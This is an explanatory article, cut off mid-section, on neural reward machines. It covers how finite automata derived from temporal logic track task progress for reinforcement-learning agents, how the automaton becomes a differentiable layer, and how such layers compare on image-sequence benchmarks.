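# Neural reward machines: automata that track a task's progress for a learned policy

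## Tasks that need memory, and the automata that describe them

A neural reward machine is a finite automaton implemented as a neural network layer. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial, error and reward. At each step of an episode, the automaton updates its record of the task's progress and outputs the reward. A second network, placed before the automaton, recognises events in raw observations such as images, and these events change the automaton's state. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) introduced the model in *Neural Reward Machines*, building on the older, purely symbolic reward machine. This section covers symbolic reward machines and the kind of task that needs them.

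The usual model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution p(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ ≤ 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy π(a | s) gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so a policy can achieve the highest expected return using only the current state.

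Many ordinary tasks break the restriction. In the example used from here on, an agent moves about a grid and must reach the pickaxe, then the door, without touching lava. At each step, exactly one of four symbols holds (pickaxe, door, lava or empty), depending on the cell the agent stands on. The agent sees an image of the grid with itself in it, and a visit to the pickaxe leaves no trace in that image. When the agent arrives at the door, it receives +1 if it has already been to the pickaxe and nothing otherwise, though the image is the same in both cases. A reward that depends on the history of the episode in this way is called a non-Markovian reward.

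Shrinking the grid to a corridor of three cells shows how much the missing memory slows the agent. The pickaxe is on the left, the door is on the right, and the agent starts in the empty cell between them. With memory, the task takes three steps: left, right, right. A policy that sees only the image must use the same action probabilities every time the agent is in the middle cell. If it always goes left there, the agent never reaches the door, and if it always goes right, the agent never fetches the pickaxe. The best such policy chooses left or right with equal probability in the middle cell and takes seven steps on average.

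One remedy is a recurrent neural network, which condenses the whole sequence of images into a vector that it passes to the policy. This requires no prior knowledge of the task, but, as Umili and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that the vector keeps the facts the reward depends on. Someone who already knows the task can write a description of it instead.

### From a formula to a machine

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for statements about order in time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs, and its formulas describe infinite sequences. Episodes end, so work on rewards often uses the finite version, LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) examined in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Formulas join symbols by "and", "or" and "not", and add operators about time. Three of these matter here:

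- "Eventually φ" is true at a step if φ holds at that step or at some later one.
- "Always φ" is true if φ holds from that step to the end of the sequence.
- "φ until ψ" is true if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.

"Eventually" and "always" are both defined from "until". "Eventually ψ" is short for "true until ψ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ". Some formulas mean something different on finite sequences. On an infinite sequence, "always eventually φ" requires φ to recur forever. De Giacomo and Vardi observe that on a finite one, it requires only that φ hold at the last step.

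The running task, written with U for "until", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", is

¬lava U (pickaxe ∧ (¬lava U door)).

The formula requires the agent to avoid lava until it reaches the pickaxe, and from that step to avoid lava until it reaches the door. It puts no condition on what happens after the door. A stricter formula, "always not lava, and eventually (pickaxe and eventually door)", also forbids lava after the door. If the episode ends at the door, the two formulas are equivalent.

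Any LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, which has finitely many states and exactly one next state for each state and symbol, and accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula. The formula here is small enough to translate by hand, by working out after each symbol what remains to be done. This uses the fact that "φ until ψ" holds now if and only if ψ holds now, or φ holds now and "φ until ψ" holds at the next step.

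In the starting state, q0, the whole formula remains to be satisfied. An empty cell or the door changes nothing, since neither is lava or the pickaxe. Lava makes the formula false, which leads to the failure state, q3. The pickaxe leads to q1, where only the inner part, ¬lava U door, remains. (Strictly, "the inner part or the whole formula" remains, but any sequence that satisfies the whole formula also satisfies the inner part, so the second option adds nothing.) From q1, the door leads to the success state, q2, lava leads to q3, and an empty cell or the pickaxe changes nothing. Both q2 and q3 are absorbing, meaning that no symbol leads out of them.

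An automaton that only accepts or rejects would treat q0, q1 and q3 alike, as "not satisfied". For a reward, it helps to distinguish a task that is not yet satisfied from one that can no longer be satisfied. A Moore machine, which is a finite automaton that emits an output in each state, can make this distinction by giving the states different outputs. Here the outputs are numbers.

| State | Meaning | pickaxe | door | lava | empty | Reward |
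|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | start | q1 | q0 | q3 | q0 | 0 |
| q1 | has pickaxe | q1 | q2 | q3 | q1 | 0 |
| q2 | success | q2 | q2 | q2 | q2 | +1 |
| q3 | failure | q3 | q3 | q3 | q3 | −1 |

For the sequence door, empty, pickaxe, empty, door, the machine starts in q0 and passes through q0, q0, q1, q1, q2, with rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, +1. Visiting the door before the pickaxe has no effect. For empty, pickaxe, lava, door, the states are q0, q1, q3, q3 and the rewards are 0, 0, −1, −1. The −1 repeats because rewards are attached to states, so the machine gives the same reward at every step it stays in a state. To give a single +1 or −1, the designer must end the episode when the machine enters q2 or q3. The formula determines which sequences count as success, but the designer chooses the reward for each of the four states.

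### The reward machine

A reward machine is an automaton of this kind coupled to an environment. In the version that Umili and colleagues use, it consists of

- a finite set P of symbols,
- a finite set Q of machine states, with an initial state q0,
- a finite set R of reward values,
- a transition function δ_t : Q × P → Q, which is the body of the table above,
- a reward function δ_r : Q → R, which is its last column,
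- and a labelling function L : S → P, which maps each environment observation to the symbol that holds in it.

At step t the environment produces an observation s_t. The labelling function L turns it into a symbol, the machine moves to state q_t = δ_t(q_{t−1}, L(s_t)), and the agent receives the reward δ_r(q_t).

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that reinforcement learning treats the reward function as a black box that the agent can only query, although somebody had to program it, even for a robot in the physical world. There is therefore less reason to hide this code from the agent than to hide the physics. Researchers had already translated temporal logic into automata and given a reward when the automaton accepted. Toro Icarte and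 colleagues wanted a machine that could reward behaviour to varying degrees and whose structure a learning algorithm could exploit.

Their machine gives rewards on transitions, which makes it a Mealy machine, whereas the neural version gives them in states. A Mealy machine can need fewer states. In the running task, the step from q1 through the door could give +1 and any step into lava −1, so q2 and q3 would no longer need to be separate and could merge into a single final state. The original machine also reads a set of true propositions at each step, since several may hold at once. Four propositions make sixteen possible sets, so the table would need sixteen columns instead of four. In *DeepDFA*, their later and more general treatment of the neural layer, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) keep one symbol per step where the domain allows it. Where it does not, they note, dependencies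 among the propositions often allow an alphabet much smaller than the full collection of sets.

### Why the machine state is enough memory

Suppose the agent sees s, the machine is in q, and the agent takes action a. The environment draws the next observation s′ from p(s′ | s, a). The labelling function gives L(s′), the table gives q′ = δ_t(q, L(s′)), and the reward is δ_r(q′). Nothing earlier than the current step enters the calculation. The pair (s, q) therefore has a transition distribution of its own:

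p′((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ_t(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The pairs (s, q), called augmented states, therefore form an ordinary Markov decision process. A policy π(a | s, q) can do everything that a policy with the whole history could do. In the corridor, such a policy goes left from the middle cell in q0 and right in q1. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) notes that any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on the pairs unchanged, and that if it finds optimal policies for ordinary Markov decision processes, it finds them here too.

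The argument assumes that s alone determines the probabilities of what comes next, so only the reward needs memory. This holds when s is an image of the entire grid, but not when it shows only one room. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues give an example in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. Pressing a button makes a cookie appear in either a red or a blue room, and the agent gets +1 for eating it but sees only the room it is in. A machine with one state predicts every reward correctly (+1 for eating a cookie, otherwise 0) but provides no memory. A machine with four states, for no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the red room and a cookie in the blue room, makes the problem Markovian. Under partial observation, then, a machine can predict rewards correctly without recording what the policy needs.

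### What the structure buys

The augmented state alone does not make learning fast. A learner that treats (s, q0) and (s, q1) as unrelated has to discover the way to the door separately for each. But the learner can use the machine's table to work out what would have happened in a different machine state. Say the agent is in q0, without the pickaxe, and steps onto the door. It gets reward 0 and stays in q0. According to the table, the same movement in q1 would have led to q2 and a reward of +1. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experience. After every real step from s to s′ by action a, the algorithm produces one experience for each non-final machine state q, made up of s, q, a, the reward the machine would have given, s′, and the machine state that would have followed. It then trains on all of them. After one fall into lava, the agent therefore learns to avoid that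 cell both with and without the pickaxe.

The learner must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from steps its current policy would not have produced. Q-learning, the standard example, estimates the return from taking each action in each state and behaving optimally afterwards. The 2018 paper had already applied the same idea as Q-learning for reward machines, with a separate set of estimates for each machine state. When the estimates are stored in a table, the two methods perform identical updates and converge to an optimal policy, provided the agent tries every action in every augmented state infinitely often. The replayed steps do not distort the result, because the chance of moving from s to s′ is the same whatever state the machine is in. This reasoning fails under partial observation, where an experience may be possible in one machine state and impossible in another, so replay can bias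 the estimates.

In the experiments, the replay produced large gains when imagining the machine in a different state turned up rewards that the real run had missed. Toro Icarte and colleagues had a simulated cheetah-like robot run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 for each lap. With counterfactual experience, it completed nine laps per episode on average by the end of training. Without it, the same underlying algorithm did no better than a random policy even after 30 million steps. On another task, which required reaching a distant point through four intermediate ones, the replay helped only a little and unreliably because it seldom turned up missed rewards.

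A hierarchical method worked best for that task. It trains a separate sub-policy for each move from one machine state to another, and it reached the goal in under 90 steps. But the method is short-sighted. In the back-and-forth task, its sub-policies ran at full speed to each turning point and overshot, and the robot completed around six laps. Counterfactual experience also requires more computation, because each real step triggers several updates. On a small office grid, training on a single task took 11.9 seconds with counterfactual experience and 2.5 without. The extra computation is worthwhile when collecting steps in the environment is the main bottleneck.

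### What a finite machine cannot express

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can distinguish only finitely many kinds of history. It can reward exactly the patterns that regular expressions describe, which include sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions. For example, a machine needs only two states to check whether an episode has an even number of steps, but De Giacomo and Vardi list this among the properties that no LTLf formula can express. A designer who writes the automaton directly can therefore specify some tasks that an LTLf formula cannot.

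A standard reward machine cannot count without limit. It can require three visits to the pickaxe, with a state for each, but it cannot require as many visits to the door as there were to the pickaxe, however many that was. Several extensions add memory. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a store in which only the top item is accessible. In its example, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and then retrace its path to leave. The agent pushes each move onto the stack on the way in and pops them on the way out. Counting reward automata use counters, and with two or more they match the power of a general computer. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) lets specifications refer to numbers and strings.

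This kind of memory enlarges the problem that the policy has to solve. With four directions and one push per step, a ten-step episode allows up to 1,398,101 different stacks, and a policy that conditions on the whole stack must in principle tell them all apart. Varricchione and colleagues note that the top symbol is enough in the maze, because it determines which way to go. They also give a test for when a policy that sees only the top few symbols can do as well as one that sees the whole stack. The neural layer of Umili and colleagues has no stack or counter and can handle only regular languages.

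The automaton's size is a separate difficulty that can arise even for regular languages. The running formula produced four states, but in the worst case the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* shows where the two exponentials come from. The first construction yields a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states. Its states are sets of subformulas, and there can be exponentially many of them. A second construction makes the automaton deterministic by tracking sets of those states, which adds another exponential.

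*Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) gives LTL formulas on infinite sequences whose length grows in proportion to n, but any equivalent deterministic automaton needs at least 2^(2^n) states. That minimum is 256 states for n = 3, 65,536 for n = 4, and more than four billion for n = 5.

Formulas that people actually write seem to produce automata far smaller than the worst case. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) cites evidence that the blow-up tends not to occur in practice, and Umili and colleagues describe the automata as often quite small. The worst case is no obstacle for tasks with a handful of subgoals, like the one in the table, but it is a reason to check the automaton's size before building on it.

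### What the classical methods take as given

Everything above assumes that the machine is available. A person can write it by hand or compile it from a formula, or an algorithm can infer it from recorded episodes, as several groups had done by the time of the journal article.

It also presupposes the labelling function, and the classical work is far less flexible about this assumption. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that even the methods for learning reward machines assume a correct labelling function, and that perfect event detectors are unrealistic in many real problems. In a grid with known coordinates, the function is a lookup. When the observation is an image, labelling it is a vision problem, and training a recogniser in the usual way takes many labelled images. Detection errors can also have lasting effects. If the detector once mistakes an empty cell for the pickaxe, the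 machine moves to q1, and no later symbol in the table returns it to q0. From then on the agent heads for the door, and the machine gives a reward of +1 for a task that the agent has not done.

Toro Icarte and colleagues left open the question of what the machine's next state should be when a detector fails with some known probability. They suggested that progress might require a differentiable reward machine that could be trained by gradient descent. Umili and colleagues built one for an agent that has the transition table for its task but doesn't know what the objects in the task, such as a pickaxe, look like.

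## The automaton as a differentiable recurrent layer

A transition table holds the names of states. Gradient descent trains a neural network through many small changes to its numbers, and it cannot change a name by a small amount. The neural version of a reward machine therefore starts by writing the table as matrices. Each machine state becomes a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. In the running task, q0 is (1, 0, 0, 0) and q1 is (0, 1, 0, 0). Each symbol j has a transition matrix T_j with one row for each old state, and that row is the one-hot vector of the next state. A reward matrix R works in the same way, with one column for each possible reward. (The previous section used the letter R for the set of rewards.)

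| Old state | T_pickaxe | T_door | T_lava | T_empty | R (columns −1, 0, +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| q1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| q2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| q3 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |

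Multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix picks out one row. The product of (1, 0, 0, 0) and T_pickaxe is (0, 1, 0, 0), so the pickaxe takes the machine from q0 to q1. Multiplying that by T_door gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which is q2, and multiplying by R gives (0, 0, 1), a reward of +1. This is the same machine in different notation, but the products are also defined when the vectors contain fractions, which lets a neural network supply the symbols.

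### Uncertain symbols

The symbol grounder is a neural network that receives an observation and outputs a probability for each symbol. Its last operation is usually a softmax, which turns any list of numbers x₁, x₂, … into positive numbers that sum to 1 by replacing each x_k with e^(x_k) divided by the sum of all the e^(x_i). In the definition that Umili and colleagues gave in 2024, a neural reward machine keeps the symbols, machine states, initial state and reward values of a reward machine, but replaces its three functions with probabilities. In matrix form it has four parts:

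- the symbol grounder, which maps the observation s_t to a vector p_t of symbol probabilities,
- an initial state vector b_0, which is (1, 0, 0, 0) in the running task,
- one transition matrix T_j for each symbol j, in which the entry in row q and column q′ is the probability of moving from q to q′,
- and the reward matrix R, in which each row is a probability distribution over reward values.

At each step the machine computes a state belief b_t, which is a probability for each machine state, and a distribution over rewards:

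b_t = Σ_j p_t[j] · (b_{t−1} T_j)

reward distribution = b_t R.

For each symbol, the formula computes what the old belief would become if that symbol held. It then averages these updated beliefs, weighting each by the probability of its symbol.

Suppose the agent in the running task takes two steps, and the grounder outputs (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and then (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2), with the symbols in the order pickaxe, door, lava, empty. The machine starts in q0 with certainty. The pickaxe moves it to q1, lava moves it to q3, and the other two symbols keep it in q0. After the first step, the belief is therefore (0.2, 0.7, 0, 0.1), where 0.2 is the sum of the door and empty probabilities.

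The second step has to start from three states at once:

- q0 keeps its 0.2 if the symbol is door or empty, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
- q1 receives 0.2 × 0.1 from q0 through the pickaxe, and keeps 0.7 × 0.3 of its own through the pickaxe or an empty cell. The total is 0.23.
- q2 receives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 from q1 through the door.
- q3 keeps its 0.1 and receives 0.2 × 0.1 from q0 and 0.7 × 0.1 from q1 through lava, for a total of 0.19.

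The new belief is (0.16, 0.23, 0.42, 0.19). Multiplying it by R gives a probability of 0.19 for a reward of −1, 0.39 for 0 and 0.42 for +1.

A classical reward machine with the same grounder would take the most likely symbol at each step, pickaxe and then door, and output success with no indication of uncertainty. The neural version gives success a probability of 0.42. This probability also responds to small changes in the grounder, as gradient descent requires. If the first pickaxe probability rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the probability of success rises to 0.48.

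*NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) proves that, in a closely related layer, the belief assigns each state the total probability of all the symbol sequences that lead to it. A sequence's probability is the product of its symbols' probabilities at each step, which treats the grounder's uncertainty at one step as independent of its uncertainty at the next. In the example, only pickaxe followed by door reaches q2, so q2 has probability 0.7 × 0.6. The recursion computes the total without listing the sequences. With four symbols and 30 steps there are about 10¹⁸ sequences, while the recursion for a four-state machine needs a few thousand multiplications.

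### How it differs from an ordinary recurrent network

A recurrent network also carries a vector from one step to the next. Umili and colleagues make the comparison in their 2024 work on learning automata from labelled strings. In a simple recurrent network, the update is

h_t = σ(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + c),

where x_t is the input, h is the hidden vector, W, U and c are trained numbers, and σ is a function that bends or squashes each component. The input and the old state each pass through a matrix of their own, and the network adds the results. In the automaton layer, the input chooses the matrix that acts on the state. The door can then have one effect in q0 and another in q1 without any help from a squashing function. A simple recurrent network can learn to behave like this too, but the components of h have no fixed meaning.

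For a given sequence of symbol probabilities, the automaton layer is also linear in its state. Each observation produces one averaged matrix, Σ_j p_t[j] T_j, and the final belief is the initial vector multiplied by these matrices in turn. Casone and Peñaloza (2026) accordingly describe the automaton in *NeSyA* as a non-stationary Markov chain, one whose transition probabilities change from step to step.

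The machine in the running example has 64 numbers in its transition matrices, 12 in its reward matrix and 4 in its initial vector. When the designer already knows the task, all 80 stay fixed and training updates only the grounder. The number of transition entries is proportional to the number of symbols and to the square of the number of states, so doubling the states quadruples the entries.

### Temperature, and loading a known machine

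The same layer can learn its matrices from data, but gradient descent could push an entry below 0 or make a row sum to more than 1. To prevent this, the layer stores unrestricted parameters θ and computes each row of each matrix as softmax(θ/τ), where τ is a temperature between 0 and 1. At τ = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. As τ approaches 0, the largest entry in each row approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so the probabilistic machine turns into a deterministic one. When Umili and colleagues learn an automaton, they start τ at 1 and multiply it by a constant below 1 after each pass through the data.

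Someone who already has the machine can load it. In *DeepDFA* (2026), Umili and colleagues set each parameter to 1 where the table has a transition and to 0 elsewhere, and use the same rule for the rewards and the initial state. They note that a loaded machine does not need the softmax, since its rows are already one-hot. They keep the softmax in the equations so that one notation covers machines that are loaded and those that are not, arguing that it does not affect a loaded machine's predictions.

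That is true only at low temperatures. After the softmax, the largest entry in a row with a single 1 and three 0s is e^(1/τ) / (e^(1/τ) + 3). At τ = 1 this is 2.718 / 5.718, or 0.475, and each of the other entries is 0.175. The machine therefore follows its table with probability 0.30 and jumps to one of the four states at random with probability 0.70, so even the success and failure states are no longer absorbing.

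Like the 2026 equations, the table below applies the softmax to the initial vector too. The last column gives the belief in success, which should be 1, after the grounder reports the pickaxe and then the door, both with complete certainty.

| Temperature τ | Largest entry in a row | Chance of a random jump per step | Belief in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
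| 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.026 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 0.9997 |

The softmax blurs the reward matrix too, so at τ = 1 the layer also gets the reward wrong. For this flawless run, the most likely reward is 0, with probability 0.36, while +1 has probability 0.34. But the softmax keeps the largest entry in each row in the same position, so anyone reading the automaton off the matrices would still recover the right one.

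Leaving out the softmax, using a low temperature, or loading larger numbers fixes the problem. Loading 10 instead of 1 at τ = 1 has the same effect as setting τ to 0.1. Long episodes need more care because the chance of a random jump accumulates. At τ = 0.1, a four-state machine has about a 7% chance of at least one such jump in 400 steps. The 2024 paper on neural reward machines describes lowering the temperature as unnecessary for a known machine. This is correct if the softmax is also removed, but not if it stays at τ = 1 with parameters of 0 and 1.

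This problem affects a learned machine less because training can push its parameters further apart. With four states, an entry reaches 0.999 at τ = 1 if the largest parameter in its row exceeds the others by about 8. In experiments on learning automata, Umili and colleagues found that the continuous model and its rounded version already had the same accuracy at temperatures around 0.8.

### One symbol at a time, or several

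An automaton that reads exactly one symbol per step, like the one in the running task, is called a simple automaton. The grounder's softmax builds this assumption into the layer by making the four probabilities sum to 1.

When several of n propositions can be true at the same time, the layer needs a transition matrix for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. A symbolic automaton avoids listing them all by labelling its transitions with logical formulas. For example, one transition labelled "tired or blocked" covers every combination in which either proposition is true.

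The shorter description has a drawback when symbols exclude one another. A grounder for a symbolic automaton usually gives each proposition a separate probability and treats them as independent. Suppose it outputs 0.7 for the pickaxe and 0.1 for each of the other three. The probability that exactly one of the four holds is only 0.58. The remaining 0.42 covers situations that cannot occur in the grid, such as standing on lava and the pickaxe at once, or on nothing, not even an empty cell. The designer could add the exclusion rule to the automaton's formulas, but Umili and colleagues argue that this complicates the automaton for no benefit.

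Many real domains lie between these extremes. CAVIAR is a collection of staged surveillance videos in which actors walk about, meet and leave things behind. One task is to recognise from each frame whether two people are meeting, moving together or doing neither. The rules for these events use four propositions for each person (inactive, active, walking and running) and a ninth for whether the two are close together. These nine propositions have 512 combinations, but each person does only one of the four things at a time, which leaves 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 possible situations. Umili and colleagues make each situation a symbol and compute its probability as a product. For "both inactive and not close", they multiply the probabilities that the first person is inactive, that the second is inactive and that the two are not close. Using only these 32 symbols also removes the obstacle of nondeterminism,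 since the original automaton was nondeterministic over all 512 combinations but is deterministic over the 32 that can occur.

### Three versions of the layer

Research on such layers began with classification, where the task is to decide whether a whole sequence of images obeys a rule. In 2022, Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo, in *Grounding LTLf specifications in images*, placed an image classifier in front of a fixed automaton and trained the classifier using only labels for whole sequences. A conference version, *Grounding LTLf Specifications in Image Sequences*, followed in 2023, and later work refers to the method as FuzzyDFA. (DFA stands for deterministic finite automaton.)

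FuzzyDFA passes on degrees of truth instead of probabilities. It computes "a and b" as ab, and "a or b" as a + b − ab. To find the degree to which the machine is in a state, it takes each transition into that state, computes the "and" of the old state's degree and the truth of the transition's formula, and combines the results with "or". This reproduces the original automaton when the symbols are certain, but departs from the laws of probability when they are uncertain. In the running task, suppose the transition from q0 to itself has the formula "door or empty". Its truth at the first step is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19, whereas its probability was 0.2. After two steps, the four states have degrees 0.13, 0.21, 0.42 and 0.18, which sum to 0.94. The wording of a formula can also change its value, so if "lava" has truth 0.1, "lava or lava" has truth 0.19.

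A separate project, an early form of DeepDFA, used a recurrent network structured like a probabilistic automaton to learn automata from strings. *Visual Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, 2023) combined the two ideas and applied them to reinforcement learning. Its model already had the belief recursion and the temperature softmax, and used an image-recognition network as the grounder. The 2024 paper renamed the model the neural reward machine and allowed any grounder that outputs a probability vector, so the agent's observation could also be a pair of coordinates. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) turned to learning the automaton along with the symbols, and *DeepDFA* (2026) then presented the layer as a general component for classification and reinforcement learning.

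*NeSyA*, short for neurosymbolic automata, reached a similar recursion from symbolic automata. Manginas and colleagues use the example rule that if the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the car must not be going fast at the next step. Suppose a network gives "tired" a probability of 0.8, "blocked" 0.3 and "fast" 0.6. One transition has the formula "not fast, and tired or blocked". Three combinations of truth values satisfy it, with probabilities 0.224, 0.024 and 0.096, so the transition has a probability of 0.344, their sum. This calculation is called weighted model counting. Listing the combinations becomes slow when there are many propositions, so *NeSyA* first compiles each formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Compilation can take a lot of computation, but it happens only once, and each evaluation afterwards takes time proportional to the size of the circuit.

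*NeSyA* and DeepDFA therefore do the same calculation in a different order. *NeSyA* adds up the probabilities of all combinations that satisfy a transition's formula. DeepDFA gives each combination a matrix and adds up the matrices, weighted by the same probabilities. If the two layers contain the same deterministic automaton and receive the same probabilities for the combinations, they compute the same belief. Umili and colleagues list the practical differences as follows:

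| | DeepDFA | *NeSyA* | FuzzyDFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values passed between steps | probabilities | probabilities | degrees of truth |
| Automaton | simple | symbolic | symbolic |
| Allows random transitions and outputs | yes | no | no |
| Can learn the automaton from data | yes | no | no |

If the task description is fixed and deterministic, the last two rows matter little, and the choice between DeepDFA and *NeSyA* depends mostly on whether the symbols are mutually exclusive.

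### Tests on image sequences

Sequence classification is a useful test of the layer because the data stay the same during training, whereas in reinforcement learning a bad grounder leads to bad behaviour, which produces poor data.

Manginas and colleagues compared *NeSyA*, which uses probabilities, with FuzzyDFA, which uses degrees of truth, on artificial driving data. Each image showed three to five propositions as pairs of emojis with added noise, and the models trained on 100 sequences that obeyed a temporal rule and 100 that broke it. On the most complex rule, with six states and sequences of 30 images, *NeSyA* classified 97% of the test sequences correctly, while FuzzyDFA classified 50%, no better than guessing. Training took 3.8 minutes for *NeSyA* and 86.6 minutes for FuzzyDFA. On the simplest rule, FuzzyDFA reached 98% on sequences of 30 images but only 77% on sequences of 20. Each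 figure is an average over five runs, and some of FuzzyDFA's results varied widely between runs.

*NeSyA* also tests DeepStochLog, a general system for combining neural networks with probabilistic logic. Both systems compute the same probabilities, so the comparison was only about speed. For one training update on the hardest rule, DeepStochLog needed about 30 seconds, while *NeSyA*'s automaton-based layer needed 0.08 seconds.

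Umili and colleagues based their test of DeepDFA on the 2022 work. Its rules come from Declare, a language for describing business processes with LTLf formulas such as "whenever a happens, b happens later". The two symbols appear as handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The training set covered all 62 symbol sequences of length 1 to 5, each labeled only by whether the complete sequence obeyed the rule. The test sequences had 10 or 15 images, so a model had to apply the rule to much longer sequences than it had trained on, and to digit images it had never seen.

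Across 20 formulas, DeepDFA was more accurate than two kinds of recurrent network and a transformer. It also clearly beat FuzzyDFA and slightly beat *NeSyA* on both test lengths. The networks without an automaton had to learn the rule from the 62 sequences, while the other three models had it from the start, so the comparison with those networks mainly measures the value of knowing the rule. DeepDFA and *NeSyA* use the same belief recursion, so the small gap between them must come from something else, perhaps the way the grounder's outputs become symbol probabilities, or chance in training. Umili and colleagues ran each method ten times per formula and kept the seven runs with the highest training accuracy, so the averages show how well a method does when training goes well, but not how often training fails.

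CAVIAR is a harder test because the images come from real video. It has eight training sequences and three test sequences, with an average length of 411 frames. The automaton has three states, one for each event. A network estimates what each person is doing from the image region around them, and a fixed distance threshold determines whether the two people are close. Here the models receive a label for every frame. The score is macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three events. F1 combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it detects. The table gives the mean and standard deviation on the test sequences over ten runs, at three learning rates (the size of the steps in gradient descent).

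| Model | Trained parameters | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDFA | 258,884 | 0.53 ± 0.16 | 0.85 ± 0.11 | 0.73 ± 0.18 |
| *NeSyA* | 258,884 | 0.60 ± 0.18 | 0.85 ± 0.20 | 0.81 ± 0.18 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 399,683 | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 0.35 ± 0.19 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
| Transformer | 2,659,767 | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.68 ± 0.16 | 0.78 ± 0.14 |

The scores for *NeSyA*, the recurrent network and the transformer are identical to those that Manginas and colleagues had already published. DeepDFA matches *NeSyA*'s best mean with a smaller spread. Umili and colleagues write that the purely neural models do not exceed 0.75, but their table lists the transformer at 0.78, which reduces DeepDFA's lead over the best neural model to 0.07. With ten runs each and spreads of 0.11 and 0.14, that lead is about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference, so it could easily be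 due to chance. DeepDFA's advantage over the recurrent network is much clearer. The transformer has about ten times as many trained parameters as DeepDFA.

Repeated runs show how much the results vary with randomness in training, but not how much they depend on which three videos were used for testing. Manginas and colleagues had so little data that they set none aside for choosing a learning rate, so comparing each model at its best rate means choosing that rate by its test score. They advise taking the results "with a grain of salt".

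The labels also favour the models that contain the automaton. Human annotators had marked when each event began and ended, but their marks did not always agree with the rules, so Manginas and colleagues ran the automaton on each person's correct activities and used its output as the labels. Because the labels come from the automaton, a model that contains it can reach a perfect score by recognising the activities correctly. A designer whose automaton only approximates the real events should expect a smaller benefit.

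## Tracking the machine state and giving it to the policy

An agent has to act at every step on its current belief, and its action determines what it sees next, whereas a classifier can process a whole video before producing an output.

### One step of a running agent

Suppose the agent in the running task starts in q0 and makes a move. One time step then goes as follows.

1. The environment returns a new image.
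2. The symbol grounder turns the image into symbol probabilities, say 0.7 for the pickaxe and 0.1 each for door, lava and empty.
3. The automaton layer combines these with the old belief, (1, 0, 0, 0), and produces the new one, (0.2, 0.7, 0, 0.1).
4. The policy network extracts its own features from the image, say 64 numbers, and appends the four numbers of the belief.
5. From these 68 numbers, the policy computes a probability for each move, and the agent samples one.

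The automaton layer carries only the four belief numbers over to the next step and resets them to (1, 0, 0, 0) when a new episode begins. It has to update them before the agent acts, because otherwise an agent that had just reached the pickaxe would choose its next move as if it were still looking for it.

The loop contains no reward, because the learning algorithm needs rewards to improve the policy but a trained policy can run without them. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this arrangement. Its agents receive true rewards only during training and never have access to the true labelling function. Their network feeds the observation and the belief into the same encoder, followed by a recurrent layer. They need the recurrent layer because they see only part of the environment and may have to remember things that the task's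 automaton does not record.

### What the policy receives

A classical reward machine gives the policy the true machine state as a one-hot vector, so it needs the true symbol at every step. An agent with an uncertain grounder can either round its estimate to a single state or give the policy its full belief over states.

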